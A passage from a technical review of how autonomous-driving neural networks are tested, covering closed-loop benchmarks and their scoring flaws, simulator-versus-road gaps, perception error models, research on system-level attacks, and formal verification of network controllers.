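Autumn and Chauffeur had ranked above Rwightman in the Udacity competition, so accuracy on ordinary images did not predict stability on altered ones. Autumn's result also suggests a problem with the test. All of its inconsistencies in rain exceeded 40 degrees, which looks more like a complete breakdown than sensitivity to weather. Autumn calculates how the picture moves between successive images, and if the generated rain changed from one image to the next, it would have made this calculation wrong throughout. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier images. Their method cannot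 show which explanation is right because, as they acknowledge, it detects inconsistencies without locating faults.

### Why a steering deviation says little about danger

A large steering error in one image can be harmless, and a small one that lasts can be deadly. If a car with wheelbase *L* holds a wheel angle error δ on a straight road, then after a distance *s* it has moved sideways by roughly

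*y* = (tan δ / *L*) × *s*² / 2

A test that flags steering errors of 10 degrees or more can flag a harmless error and miss a dangerous one. If a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 kilometres an hour), a 10-degree error that lasts a twentieth of a second moves it sideways by less than 2 centimetres before the next image allows a correction. A 1-degree error that lasts two seconds moves it 2.4 metres, into the next lane.

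The deviation also doesn't account for the car's surroundings. Drifting half a metre matters more beside an oncoming lorry than on an empty road. In heavy snow, the most important response may be to slow down, but the networks in both studies had no output for speed. Both studies used recorded images, so neither could show whether a network would recover from its own mistake.

### Closed-loop benchmarks

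Testers now usually run end-to-end networks in a closed loop. This takes more computing than testing a planner, because the simulator must generate new sensor data from the car's position at every step. Bench2Drive, the most common benchmark for these networks, uses the CARLA simulator and has 220 routes, each built around one difficult situation. The score for *n* routes is:

DS = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ RCᵢ × Πⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ

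RCᵢ is the percentage of route *i* that the car completes, and each *p*ᵢⱼ is a penalty for a violation on that route, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route therefore scores 50, more than a car that stops safely after 45% of the route. The benchmark also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car completes without a violation, which is easier to interpret as a safety result.

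*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compiled published results in which UniAD had a driving score of 45.8 and succeeded on 16% of routes. SparseDriveV2 had the highest driving score, 89.2, and succeeded on 70% of routes. These rates do not show how often the networks would fail on the road, because the benchmark consists of situations chosen for their difficulty.

The routes are also short, averaging 150 metres, so errors have little time to build up. *CLEAR* (2026) also uses longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations.

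A closed-loop run on CARLA takes hours per network and its results vary between runs, so developers would like a cheaper substitute. NAVSIM takes one four-second trajectory from the network and checks it against the recorded movements of other road users. Its main score is:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC whether it stays in the drivable area. TTC measures time to collision, C comfort and EP progress. NC and DAC are multipliers on the rest of the score, so a serious collision reduces the score to zero.

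This score predicted closed-loop results fairly well, unlike plain distance from the human path. Across eight networks, its rank correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83. The collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight networks scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. SafeDrive had the best collision result but ranked only fifth in closed loop. The paper attributes this to penalties for slow driving, but that explanation is doubtful because slow driving was reported separately under the scoring rules used for this comparison.

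### When the benchmark drives the car

Closed-loop scores can be wrong too. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often ignored the network's steering. The controller computes one steering angle towards a point on the network's path, about 4 metres ahead, and another towards the next target point on the route. It uses the second angle whenever that is smaller or the car has strayed too far from its path. In some scenarios, it used the second angle in more than half of all frames.

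UniAD and another network, VAD, were tested on a ten-route subset, first with the standard controller and then with one that always followed the network. The tests also included a dummy program that ignored all sensor data and drove towards the target point at 5 metres per second.

| System | Standard controller | Network's own steering | Own steering and corrected target points |
|---|---|---|---|
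| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Dummy program | 48.6 | – | – |

UniAD's score fell by almost two thirds, and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. Most of its apparent skill had come from the controller. The dummy program's score of 48.6 shows that the standard score on these routes is a poor measure of a network's perception. With only ten routes, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but UniAD's drop is very unlikely to be.

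The last column of the table shows the scores with a different mistake corrected. In the training data, the target point was typically about 5 metres ahead of the car, but in the benchmark it was roughly ten times as far away and jumped forward in steps of tens of metres. Both networks drove better when the targets resembled those in training. A tester who saw only the original scores could have blamed the networks for an error in the test set-up.

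The benchmark's comfort score had a similar problem. It measured the share of one-second segments without harsh movement, so segments in which a car was stuck and standing still counted as comfortable. Across eight networks, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary. Scoring comfort per metre driven reduced the correlation to 0.06.

### Driving through reconstructed recordings

CARLA's streets are computer graphics, so a network trained on real images may fail there only because the streets look different from real ones. Neural reconstruction instead uses camera images from a recorded drive to build a three-dimensional model of the scene, then renders what the cameras would have recorded from a slightly different position. This lets the car leave the recorded path, which ordinary replay does not allow. HUGSIM, for example, represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of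 colour, a technique called Gaussian splatting.

*LaWanle* (2026), a paper on why leading driving models fail at simple turns, cites NeuroNCAP, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey as simulators for this kind of work. The simulated images are least reliable where the recording has the least information, such as behind a parked van or several metres from the original path, and a failing car is likely to end up there. Other road users can also behave unrealistically. In the AlpaSim tests in *Lao Siji* (2026), they repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. According to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, HUGSIM scores the trajectory that the network predicted, not the one the car drove.

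*Lao Siji* also shows how hard it is to compare networks fairly. It tests openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, against networks from several design families in three reconstruction-based simulators. Each network needs the cameras, timing and vehicle data it was trained with, so the test software has to convert the simulator's images for each one. Openpilot has no route input, so the software gives it navigation commands as if the driver wanted to turn. For one network, the software's per-scene results differed from the published ones by an average of only 0.014, but a conversion error could still affect the others.

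### Models that combine vision, language and action

Some newer driving networks, called vision-language-action models, contain a language model. They take in images and output driving actions, and some also output text about the situation. Their developers mostly evaluate the driving on the same benchmarks as other networks. SimLingo, which outputs both reasoning and actions, scored 86.0 on Bench2Drive and completed 67% of the routes without a violation. SparseDriveV2, which has no language model, did slightly better, at 89.2 and 70%. The comfort correction also moved SimLingo sharply down that ranking.

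*Lao Siji* includes another such model, AutoVLA, among the networks that it runs in reconstructed scenes, and Bench2Drive-VL extends Bench2Drive to vision-language models.

A driving score does not measure whether the network's text is true or related to the car's action. In a simulator, a tester can compare a statement such as "a pedestrian is crossing" with the actual position of every road user, and can look for contradictions, such as text about giving way while the car accelerates. Removing the pedestrian and running the scene again is a stronger test, because both the text and the path should change. If only the text changes, it is a poor guide to why the car drives as it does, and engineers should not rely on it to find faults.

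### Forecasting trouble to decide where to search

Most simulated drives end without a collision, and a search that restarts every drive from the beginning spends most of its time on uneventful road. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses in successful drives and tests only the seconds around them. It works as follows:

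1. The tool records the positions, speeds and directions of all road users during a drive without a failure.
2. It looks for vehicles that came within 10 metres of the car and pedestrians who came within 50 metres, and checks whether their paths crossed the car's.
3. If the paths did not cross, it makes small changes to the car's speed and rate of turn and checks whether any of the resulting paths would have come within 2 metres of the other road user.
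4. It ranks the risky moments and cuts out a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each of the top ones.
5. It makes four altered versions of each clip, by replacing the nearest road user with another model or changing a vehicle's steering, and runs them.

The forecast uses only movement data, so it works without access to the network. Naziri and Stocco applied it to two end-to-end systems, InterFuser and TransFuser, on 120 CARLA routes, excluding those where the system already failed. They compared it with choosing moments at random and with SelfOracle, which flags camera images unlike its training data. For InterFuser, they also ran an exhaustive search that tested a clip around every second. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions, with 10-second clips and up to four risky moments per route.

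| Method | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 33 | 21 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 |
| Exhaustive search | 233 | – |

For InterFuser, Foresee found 40% of the collisions that the exhaustive search found, in about a tenth of the time (6.4 hours instead of 66.5). The benefit for TransFuser was much less clear, and the difference from random selection was statistically very small. A simpler method that selected moments by distance alone found more TransFuser collisions than Foresee did (34), but it needed 384 moments, compared with 179 for Foresee.

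Foresee also found failures missed by DriveFuzz, an existing tool that varies whole scenarios. DriveFuzz found 33 failures in InterFuser and 37 in TransFuser over two rounds. On routes where DriveFuzz had found none, Foresee found another 31 in InterFuser and 17 in TransFuser.

Some of these collisions may not be the tested system's fault. When Foresee changes a vehicle's steering, it picks a random value from the whole range that the simulator accepts. If a car in the next lane suddenly swerves into the tested car, the collision may be impossible for any driver to avoid. Naziri and Stocco count all collisions without checking whether they were avoidable, so a tester would need to add that check before treating the collisions as faults in the system.

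### Are end-to-end networks easier or harder to test?

End-to-end networks are arguably easier to test because there are fewer things to test. Apollo 5.0 had 28 learned models and a lot of code between them, and testers of such a system need labels, measures and pass marks for many separate outputs. An end-to-end network has no message formats to mismatch, and it loses less information because its parts exchange detailed numerical data instead of a short list of objects. Testers can concentrate on whether the car drives safely.

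Unlike an end-to-end network, a modular system lets engineers test its planner on object lists, without realistic images, and makes failures much easier to explain. Naziri and Stocco also ran Foresee on Apollo 8, a modular system, and recorded 30 failures, 21 of them collisions with objects such as walls and poles. The failures happened when another vehicle moved into the car's lane. The planner produced a sharp swerve, the control component overcorrected, and the car swung from side to side until it left the lane. Engineers can therefore look for fixes in the planner and the control component.

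One study of InterFuser looked for patterns in time to collision, distance and relative speed, and trained a classifier to predict which encounters would lead to a failure. In four of the five types of scenario, the classifier recognised between 64% and 86% of the dangerous encounters, but at best 41% of its warnings were correct. Even if such a classifier were perfect, it would show when the network fails but not which part of its learned behaviour to correct.

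Retraining an end-to-end network adds to the testing because no earlier driving result is safe to reuse. If engineers retrain a separate pedestrian detector instead, they can compare its detections with the old version's and reject a worse detector before running any simulation. They still have to test the whole vehicle afterwards, because a more accurate detector can make a planner tuned to the old one perform worse, but earlier tests of the planner on perfect object lists remain valid.

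## Do failures found in component and simulator tests occur on the road?

A network's mistake can cause harm only if it changes what the vehicle does, which depends on the other components, the vehicle's speed and its distance from obstacles. If testers have seen that change only in a simulator, a real vehicle may not behave the same way. Both component and simulator tests can therefore miss real failures or report ones that would never happen on the road.

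### Two detectors with the same recall

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres per second) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs *v*²/(2*a*), or about 16 metres, to stop. If a pedestrian first becomes visible 30 metres ahead, the car can travel another 14 metres, which takes about one second, before it must brake. At 10 pictures a second, the detector can miss her in about ten pictures in a row before a collision becomes unavoidable. If the car starts braking half a second after that point, it hits her at about 33 kilometres an hour.

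Two detectors can both have a recall of 95% but differ in how often they miss the same pedestrian repeatedly. If one detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of pictures, and each miss is independent of the last, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. If another finds 95% of pedestrians in every picture but never finds the other 5%, perhaps because they wear dark coats at night, it misses one pedestrian in twenty in all ten pictures.

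Real detectors fall between the two, because successive pictures of the same person look alike. If *r* is the probability that the detector misses a person after missing them in the previous picture, the probability that it misses them in all of the first ten pictures is 0.05 × *r*⁹.

| Probability that another miss follows a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent misses) | 1 in 10 trillion |
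| 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 50 |
| 100% (the same people every time) | 1 in 20 |

A tester can estimate *r* from labelled video but not from unrelated photographs. A small error in *r* matters more than a small error in recall.

The risk also depends on the code that processes the detector's output. Many trackers wait for several detections before reporting a new object, so that the car doesn't brake for a single false one. If the tracker needs three detections in a row, scattered misses can also keep it from reporting an object for the whole second. The first detector's risk then rises from 1 in 10 trillion to about 1 in 1,700 with the same network.

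The time available, *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*), also shrinks quickly with speed. For the same pedestrian at 30 metres, it is 0.4 seconds at 60 kilometres an hour, and at 70 the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes at once. The sample requirement from Tuncali and colleagues, correct classification within one second of a road user becoming visible to the lidar, is therefore just strict enough at 50 kilometres an hour and too lenient at 60. Even at 50, it leaves no time for computing a path or building up brake pressure. A pass mark for a perception component is only meaningful for a given speed, viewing distance and braking rate.

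### Offline and online tests of the same network

Steering networks show the same problem in a different form. Suppose a network's errors push the car 1 centimetre to the left with every picture, but the network also corrects a share *c* of the car's current distance *y* from the lane centre:

*y*(*t*+1) = (1 − *c*) × *y*(*t*) + 1 cm

In an offline test, a human driver has kept the car near the centre, so *y* is close to zero and the measured error is about 1 centimetre whatever *c* is. In an online test, a car steered by a network with *c* = 0.1 settles 10 centimetres from the centre. With *c* = 0, the car is 1 metre from the centre after 100 pictures. If unfamiliar off-centre views make the network steer slightly further away (*c* = −0.02), the car is more than 3 metres from the centre after the same number of pictures.

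Researchers have run both offline and online tests on the same networks. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a systematic mapping of 235 studies, cites comparisons in which the two kinds of test identified different inputs as causes of failure. When reporting an earlier experiment with a model car, Lambertenghi and colleagues made a stronger claim, based on comparisons by Haq and colleagues and by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, that tests of a network alone often miss critical failures of the whole system.

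On nuPlan, open-loop and closed-loop tests ranked planners in nearly opposite orders, which supports the same conclusion. But the mismatch is partly due to the choice of offline measure, since NAVSIM's score followed closed-loop results much better than distance from the human path did. An offline test can help reject bad versions with little effort, as long as someone has checked that its score tracks driving performance.

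### Attacks that reach the vehicle

Security researchers have had to consider whether a network's failure affects the car, because an attacker who only fools the network has achieved little. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack. A model-level attack makes the network itself fail, for example by giving a wrong class or taking too long. A system-level attack changes something in the vehicle's surroundings and makes the vehicle break one of its functional or safety requirements, which can happen only if no later component corrects the network's wrong output.

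Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which successful attacks on a model did not always cause a system failure, largely because the attacks' designers had ignored the vehicle's physical properties, such as its acceleration limits, steering rate limits and sensor positions. In the braking example, a printed pattern that hides the pedestrian for half a second causes no collision at 50 kilometres an hour but does cause one at 60.

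The taxonomy draws on 21 papers, which the reviewers chose for examining system-level effects. Their search returned 9,748 papers, many of them unrelated, which they cut to 1,125 by venue before judging the content. These counts show how rarely researchers follow an attack all the way to the vehicle's behaviour, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed. A developer would have to try the published attacks on a particular car's full software to learn what share of them would endanger that car.

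Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also cite Salay and colleagues, who describe a missing link between safety requirements for the whole system and performance guarantees for its components. The two main ways to supply that link are to run a simulated drive with a statistical description of the network's errors or with the network itself.

### Perception error models

A perception error model replaces the sensors and perception software in a simulation with a statistical model of their mistakes. If *W* is the true list of road users and *E* the error, the planner receives *W* + *E* and responds with

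*R* = DP(*W* + *E*)

where DP is the driving policy, meaning the software that decides what the car does. To build the model, engineers run the real perception system on labelled recordings, compare its output with the labels and fit probabilities to the differences. During a simulated drive, the model takes the true object list, draws errors from those probabilities and passes on the altered list. The simulator does not have to produce camera images, which saves most of the computing time.

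The simplest version draws a new error for every picture, so it would assign the second detector above the same 10⁻¹³ as the first. A useful model therefore has to include how errors persist. It also has to include the object's position, since range and blind spots affect detection; its type, since large objects are easier to find; and how much of it other objects hide. Piazzoni and colleagues (2023) built such a model from the output of Apollo's perception system on the public nuScenes recordings. They fitted separate hidden Markov models, which move between unobserved states with fixed probabilities, for different areas around the car and different degrees of occlusion.

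Error models also let testers study rare failures with fewer simulations. Suppose a miss follows a miss half the time, so that ten in a row occur once in 10,000 encounters. A thousand simulated encounters would probably contain none. With importance sampling, the tester simulates errors more often than they really occur and corrects the estimate afterwards. If the tester raises *r*, the chance that a miss follows a miss, from 50% to 90%, about 19 of the thousand encounters contain ten misses in a row. Weighting each of these by (0.5/0.9)⁹, or about 0.005, again gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, but one based on 19 observed failures. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2023) used an adaptive form of importance sampling to estimate collision probabilities in emergency braking.

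Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) constructed perception errors that score well on standard quality metrics but still make a planner fail in the CARLA simulator. This is direct evidence that a component with a good score can still be dangerous, at least when someone looks for the worst case. It does not show how often a real detector makes such errors.

Every error model is limited by the data it is built from. If the recordings contain no wheelchair users, the model applies the error rate of other pedestrians to them, and running more simulated drives will not correct it. The model is also out of date as soon as engineers retrain the network. It is better suited to measuring how many perception errors a planner can tolerate than to finding new perception errors.

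### Putting the real network in the loop

To find new errors, a tester has to run the network. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework in which a simulator renders the scene, the real perception network processes the images, and a controller drives the simulated car, whose movement changes the next image. The paper's tool, Sim-ATAV, changes features of the scene, such as the colour of a car and the movements of other road users, instead of altering pixels. An engineer can therefore describe and rebuild the situation behind every failure it finds.

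Earlier researchers first looked for single images that fooled the network, then checked in simulation whether those errors caused unsafe driving. This takes less computation, but it can miss dangerous sequences in which no single image looks like a failure. Tuncali and colleagues use falsification, searching the closed-loop drives directly for ones that violate a formal requirement.

The robustness value of a run is strongly negative for a high-speed collision and close to zero for one at very low speed. Sim-ATAV can search for runs with values close to zero, called glancing cases. These are more useful to an engineer because slightly earlier detection or slightly harder braking would probably have prevented the contact, whereas a violent collision may have been unavoidable.

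The extended 2019 version adds models of lidar and radar and tests requirements for components and for the whole system in the same run. This lets Tuncali and colleagues search automatically for sensor failures that lead to collisions. If the network classifies a pedestrian too late but the car still stops, the rest of the system compensated for the error. If the network classifies her on time and the car still hits her, the fault lies elsewhere or the component requirement is too lenient. If both requirements fail, the perception error may have caused the collision. The tester can check by repeating the run with the true object list. If the collision no longer occurs, the perception error was necessary for it.

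Running all the components together also reveals effects that separate tests miss. For example, a hard turn changes the effective range of a roof-mounted sensor, so the planner's manoeuvre can reduce what the perception system detects. An error model fitted to gentle driving would not include this effect.

But if the network misses a simulated pedestrian, the drive cannot show whether she was hard to see or only looked artificial.

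### False confidence and false alarms

The difference between a simulated test and its real counterpart, the reality gap, can mislead a tester in two directions. A simulator gives false confidence when the system passes there and fails on the road. It gives a false alarm when the system fails there and would pass on the road. Suppose a tester could run 1,000 scenarios both ways, with these hypothetical results:

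| | Fails on the road | Passes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the simulator | 30 | 60 |
| Passes in the simulator | 10 | 900 |

Simulator and road tests give the same result in 93% of scenarios, but the simulator misses 10 of the 40 failures that occur on the road, and 60 of the 90 failures it predicts do not occur there. When most scenarios are easy, overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a simulator predicts real failures.

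A false alarm wastes engineers' time and may lead them to retrain a network to fix a problem that does not exist, whereas false confidence leaves a dangerous fault in the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest in their mapping that stricter pass criteria may be appropriate where false confidence is the greater danger, provided that testers also report the extra false alarms. For example, a tester could require the simulated car to stop 2 metres short of the pedestrian instead of just avoiding contact.

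False confidence is harder to measure than false alarms. A team that repeats its simulated failures on a test track learns which of them were false alarms (the top row of the table). To find false confidence (the bottom row), it must also test scenarios on the track that the car passed in simulation, and most of those tests will find no failures.

### The same course, simulated and real

The model-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues is small, but it contains both kinds of error. They ran two driving systems around indoor courses in full simulation, with mixed real and virtual sensor data, with everything real, and with a real car that received only simulated sensor data. One system was an end-to-end network that steered from camera images, and the other was a modular system that grouped lidar points into obstacles and planned a path around them. The easy course had obstacles on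 straight sections, and the hard one had them on a bend and just after it. The second room had a background that the network had not seen in training. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| System and course | All real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
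| End-to-end, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

For the end-to-end network, the simulator tests gave a false alarm on the hard course and false confidence in the second room. The network had been trained on about 180,000 real images of the first room, and the simulated images looked so different that it left the track while avoiding obstacles. In the second room, the real background confused the network, but the simulator's simpler scenery did not. A developer therefore could not correct for this simulator by assuming that it is always too strict or always too lenient, even for the same network.

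To find the cause of the modular system's four failures, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard course, so perception had caused the failures. The average difference between the simulated and real paths also fell, from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The fault had not appeared in simulation because the simulator gave perception cleaner data than the real sensor did. The researchers could not run the same check on the end-to-end network.

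The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. In left turns its turning radius was 45% too small, and at fixed throttle settings it travelled about 30% too far. Putting the real car in the loop removed the turning error. But the end-to-end network still received simulated images and again failed all five runs on the hard course, so at least in this experiment, realistic movement did not make up for unrealistic images.

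These are few runs on few courses. If the modular system had been equally likely to fail in both settings, a split as uneven as 0 out of eight in one and 4 out of eight in the other would still occur about 8% of the time. That system's obstacle detector was a clustering algorithm, not a neural network, so its failures are evidence about perception in general more than about learned perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap, and that a model car lacks the suspension and weight distribution of a full-size one. They expect industrial simulators to have similar problems, but of a different size.

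### What 235 studies measured

Much larger bodies of work address the question less directly. For their mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues started with 4,195 publications since 2018 and kept 235 that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and the real world. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce it, for example by making simulated images more realistic or connecting real hardware to a simulator. The other 56 only measure it.

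Nearly all the studies report an evaluation, but usually of only one kind. The mapping sorts the main measurements into four families by what they compare: sensor data or perception results, driving behaviour, the vehicle's physical motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from at least two families, and three report all four. Safety outcomes are the least common, with 34 studies, compared with 107 for sensors and perception. In 89 studies, no driving function was under test because the researchers were examining the simulator or test equipment.

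A difference in the images matters to a tester only if it changes the car's behaviour and that change alters the test result. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. Smoother road texture may raise an image-similarity score without changing how the car drives. During a delay of a tenth of a second, which no image score would register, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres. That turns a pass into a failure if the simulated car stopped less than 1.4 metres from the pedestrian, but doesn't affect the result otherwise. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many of the 61 studies traced these steps, because a study can use two kinds of measurement without connecting them.

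The mapping covers only peer-reviewed work in English from one database, so it omits the internal comparisons that car makers run between their simulators and their fleets. Four fifths of the studies released no code or data, which makes their claims hard to check.

Paired tests can make an imperfect simulator useful without closing the gap. Sim2Val, one of the methods that the mapping describes, uses a statistical technique called control variates. The tester runs some scenarios both on the road and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. In the basic form of the technique, the estimate of real performance is

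real average + β × (simulated average over all scenarios − simulated average over the paired ones)

where β depends on how strongly the two results vary together. If the paired scenarios happened to be easier than usual, the simulator reveals this and the formula corrects for it. With a correlation of 0.9 and a very large number of simulated runs, 100 paired tests give about the precision of 525 road tests alone. With a correlation of 0.3 they are worth only about 110. The method also assumes that the paired scenarios represent the rest, and it cannot recover a type of failure that appears in neither set.

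### Simulators that disagree

Testers could run each scenario in two simulators and trust the results on which both agree. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) collected data to examine this by running 592 scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a detailed one. The fast simulators simplified the vehicle's motion and gave one of the two driving systems tested the true positions of obstacles instead of lidar data. The detailed ones, CARLA and BeamNG.tech, modelled the vehicle's physics more fully.

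The fast and detailed simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, and on 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. But nearly all of this agreement was on scenarios that the car passed. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. It is unclear which kind reported more failures. According to the paper's text, the fast simulators mostly missed failures that the detailed ones found, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply that they more often reported failures that the detailed ones did not.

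SimFusion, the tool built on these results, trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators will agree. If agreement seems likely, it runs only the fast one. Within a fixed time limit, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. But it can miss failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of those with a crossing pedestrian failed in the detailed one, as did 16% of those for FrenetiX.

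"Confirmed" here means confirmed in the detailed simulator. SimFusion's tests involved no real vehicle, so its results show how to find failures in CARLA faster, but not how many of those failures would happen on a road. Two simulators can also agree because they share a mistake, such as modelling pedestrians who never hesitate. The mapping discusses other tools that combine simulators, including MultiSim, which searches for failures across several of them. It also concludes that agreement between simulators does not establish that their results match reality.

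Repeated runs of one scenario in the same simulator can end differently, for example when the driving software and the simulator run in parallel and a message arrives one step later. Suppose a scenario fails in 20% of runs. If a developer runs it once before a software update and once after, the two results will differ 32% of the time even if the update changed nothing. Even ten runs would all pass about 11% of the time. Testers therefore need to repeat important scenarios and compare failure rates rather than single results.

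Repeating a simulator test reduces only the uncertainty caused by random variation between runs. A thousand runs with unrealistic images can give a very precise failure rate for those images, but that rate may differ from the failure rate on the road.

### Which components suffer most from the gap?

The gap between simulation and reality appears to be largest for camera perception and for end-to-end networks that rely on cameras. These systems take in the detailed appearance of the world, which is the hardest thing to reproduce in a simulator, and training can make them depend on features that no engineer chose. In the model-car experiment, replacing the simulated camera images with real ones that contained virtual obstacles made the number of failures consistent with real driving on every course. Tests on recorded real images also avoid this gap, but the car's actions cannot change the recording.

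Lidar is probably easier to simulate because it measures distance rather than colour or texture. The new background in the second room did not affect the modular system, which used only lidar to detect obstacles. But clean simulated points can still hide a detector's faults, as they did on the hard course.

Prediction and planning take object lists as input, so unrealistic images do not affect them directly. Their test results depend instead on whether the simulated road users behave like people and whether the object lists contain realistic errors. A planner that receives perfect lists is likely to look safer than it is. Testers can reduce this problem with an error model. Making simulated road users behave realistically is harder, as nuPlan's overly passive traffic shows. Traffic realism is the most common subject among the mapped studies on scenarios and road users, with 50 studies, but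 this count reflects researchers' interest rather than the size of the gap between simulation and the road.

The gap in control between simulator and road comes from tyres, brakes, steering and delays. Engineers can measure these on a track with simple, repeatable manoeuvres and adjust the simulated vehicle to match. Matching the appearance of every possible street is harder. Errors in the vehicle model still matter close to the limit of tyre grip. If a simulator assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared and a wet road allows only 5, the stopping distance from 50 kilometres an hour grows from 16 to 19 metres.

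Localisation is the component researchers know least about. None of the 235 studies treats it as the main aspect of the gap, seven examine position estimation in some form, and 105 use a test set-up that leaves it out. A simulator that gives the car its exact position cannot show what happens when tall buildings disturb the satellite signal and shift the car's estimated position half a metre to the left.

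## Can a driving network be proved safe over a range of inputs?

A test shows what a network does with one input, but the network may fail on a very similar one. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) represents the network as a function *F* and defines the property as *F*(*x*) lying in a set of acceptable outputs *A* for every *x* in an input set *X*. For example, *X* could contain every version of a road picture in which no pixel changes by more than 1%, and *A* every steering angle within half a degree of the original angle. The proof uses the network's parameters, so only someone with access to them can carry it out.

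### An interval through a tiny network

Suppose a network takes one input *x*, the strength of fog from 0 to 1, and outputs a steering angle *y* in degrees, which must stay between −0.8 and 0.8. It has two hidden units of the common ReLU type, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 0.5)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Interval propagation passes the whole range of *x* through the network at once. If *x* is between 0 and 1, so is *h*₁. The value *x* − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so *h*₂ is between 0 and 0.5. The lower bound on the output is the lowest *h*₁ minus the highest *h*₂, or 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the upper bound is the highest *h*₁ minus the lowest *h*₂, or 1 − 0 = 1.

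This bound is sound, meaning no output can fall outside it. But it is too wide to prove the requirement, even though the true outputs only range from 0 to 0.5. An output of 1 would need *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0, and no single value of *x* gives both. A failed proof is therefore not evidence of a fault. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the same problem in image classifiers, where loose approximations lead a verifier to reject inputs on which the network is robust.

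### Splitting the range and tightening the bound

One remedy is to split the range and bound each piece separately.

| Range of *x* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Bound on *y* | True *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 |

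The last three pieces cover the whole range, and none of their bounds exceeds 0.75, so the requirement holds for every fog strength.

The other remedy is to keep track of how each unit depends on *x*. CROWN, a widely used method, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For *x* between 0 and 1, *h*₂ never rises above 0.5*x* and never falls below *x* − 0.5, while *h*₁ is simply *x*. This gives:

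*y* ≥ *x* − 0.5*x* = 0.5*x* ≥ 0

*y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5

These limits are exact, and finding them took no splitting. In a real network, the lines fit less well and the bounds get looser from layer to layer. Modern tools therefore use branch and bound, which computes a bound, splits the problem wherever the bound is too loose, and repeats.

### Reluplex and the cost of exact answers

Katz, Barrett and colleagues made exact answers practical for small networks with *Reluplex* (2017). Each ReLU is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard technique for linear constraints, can determine whether any input breaks the requirement. But *n* units have up to 2*ⁿ* combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

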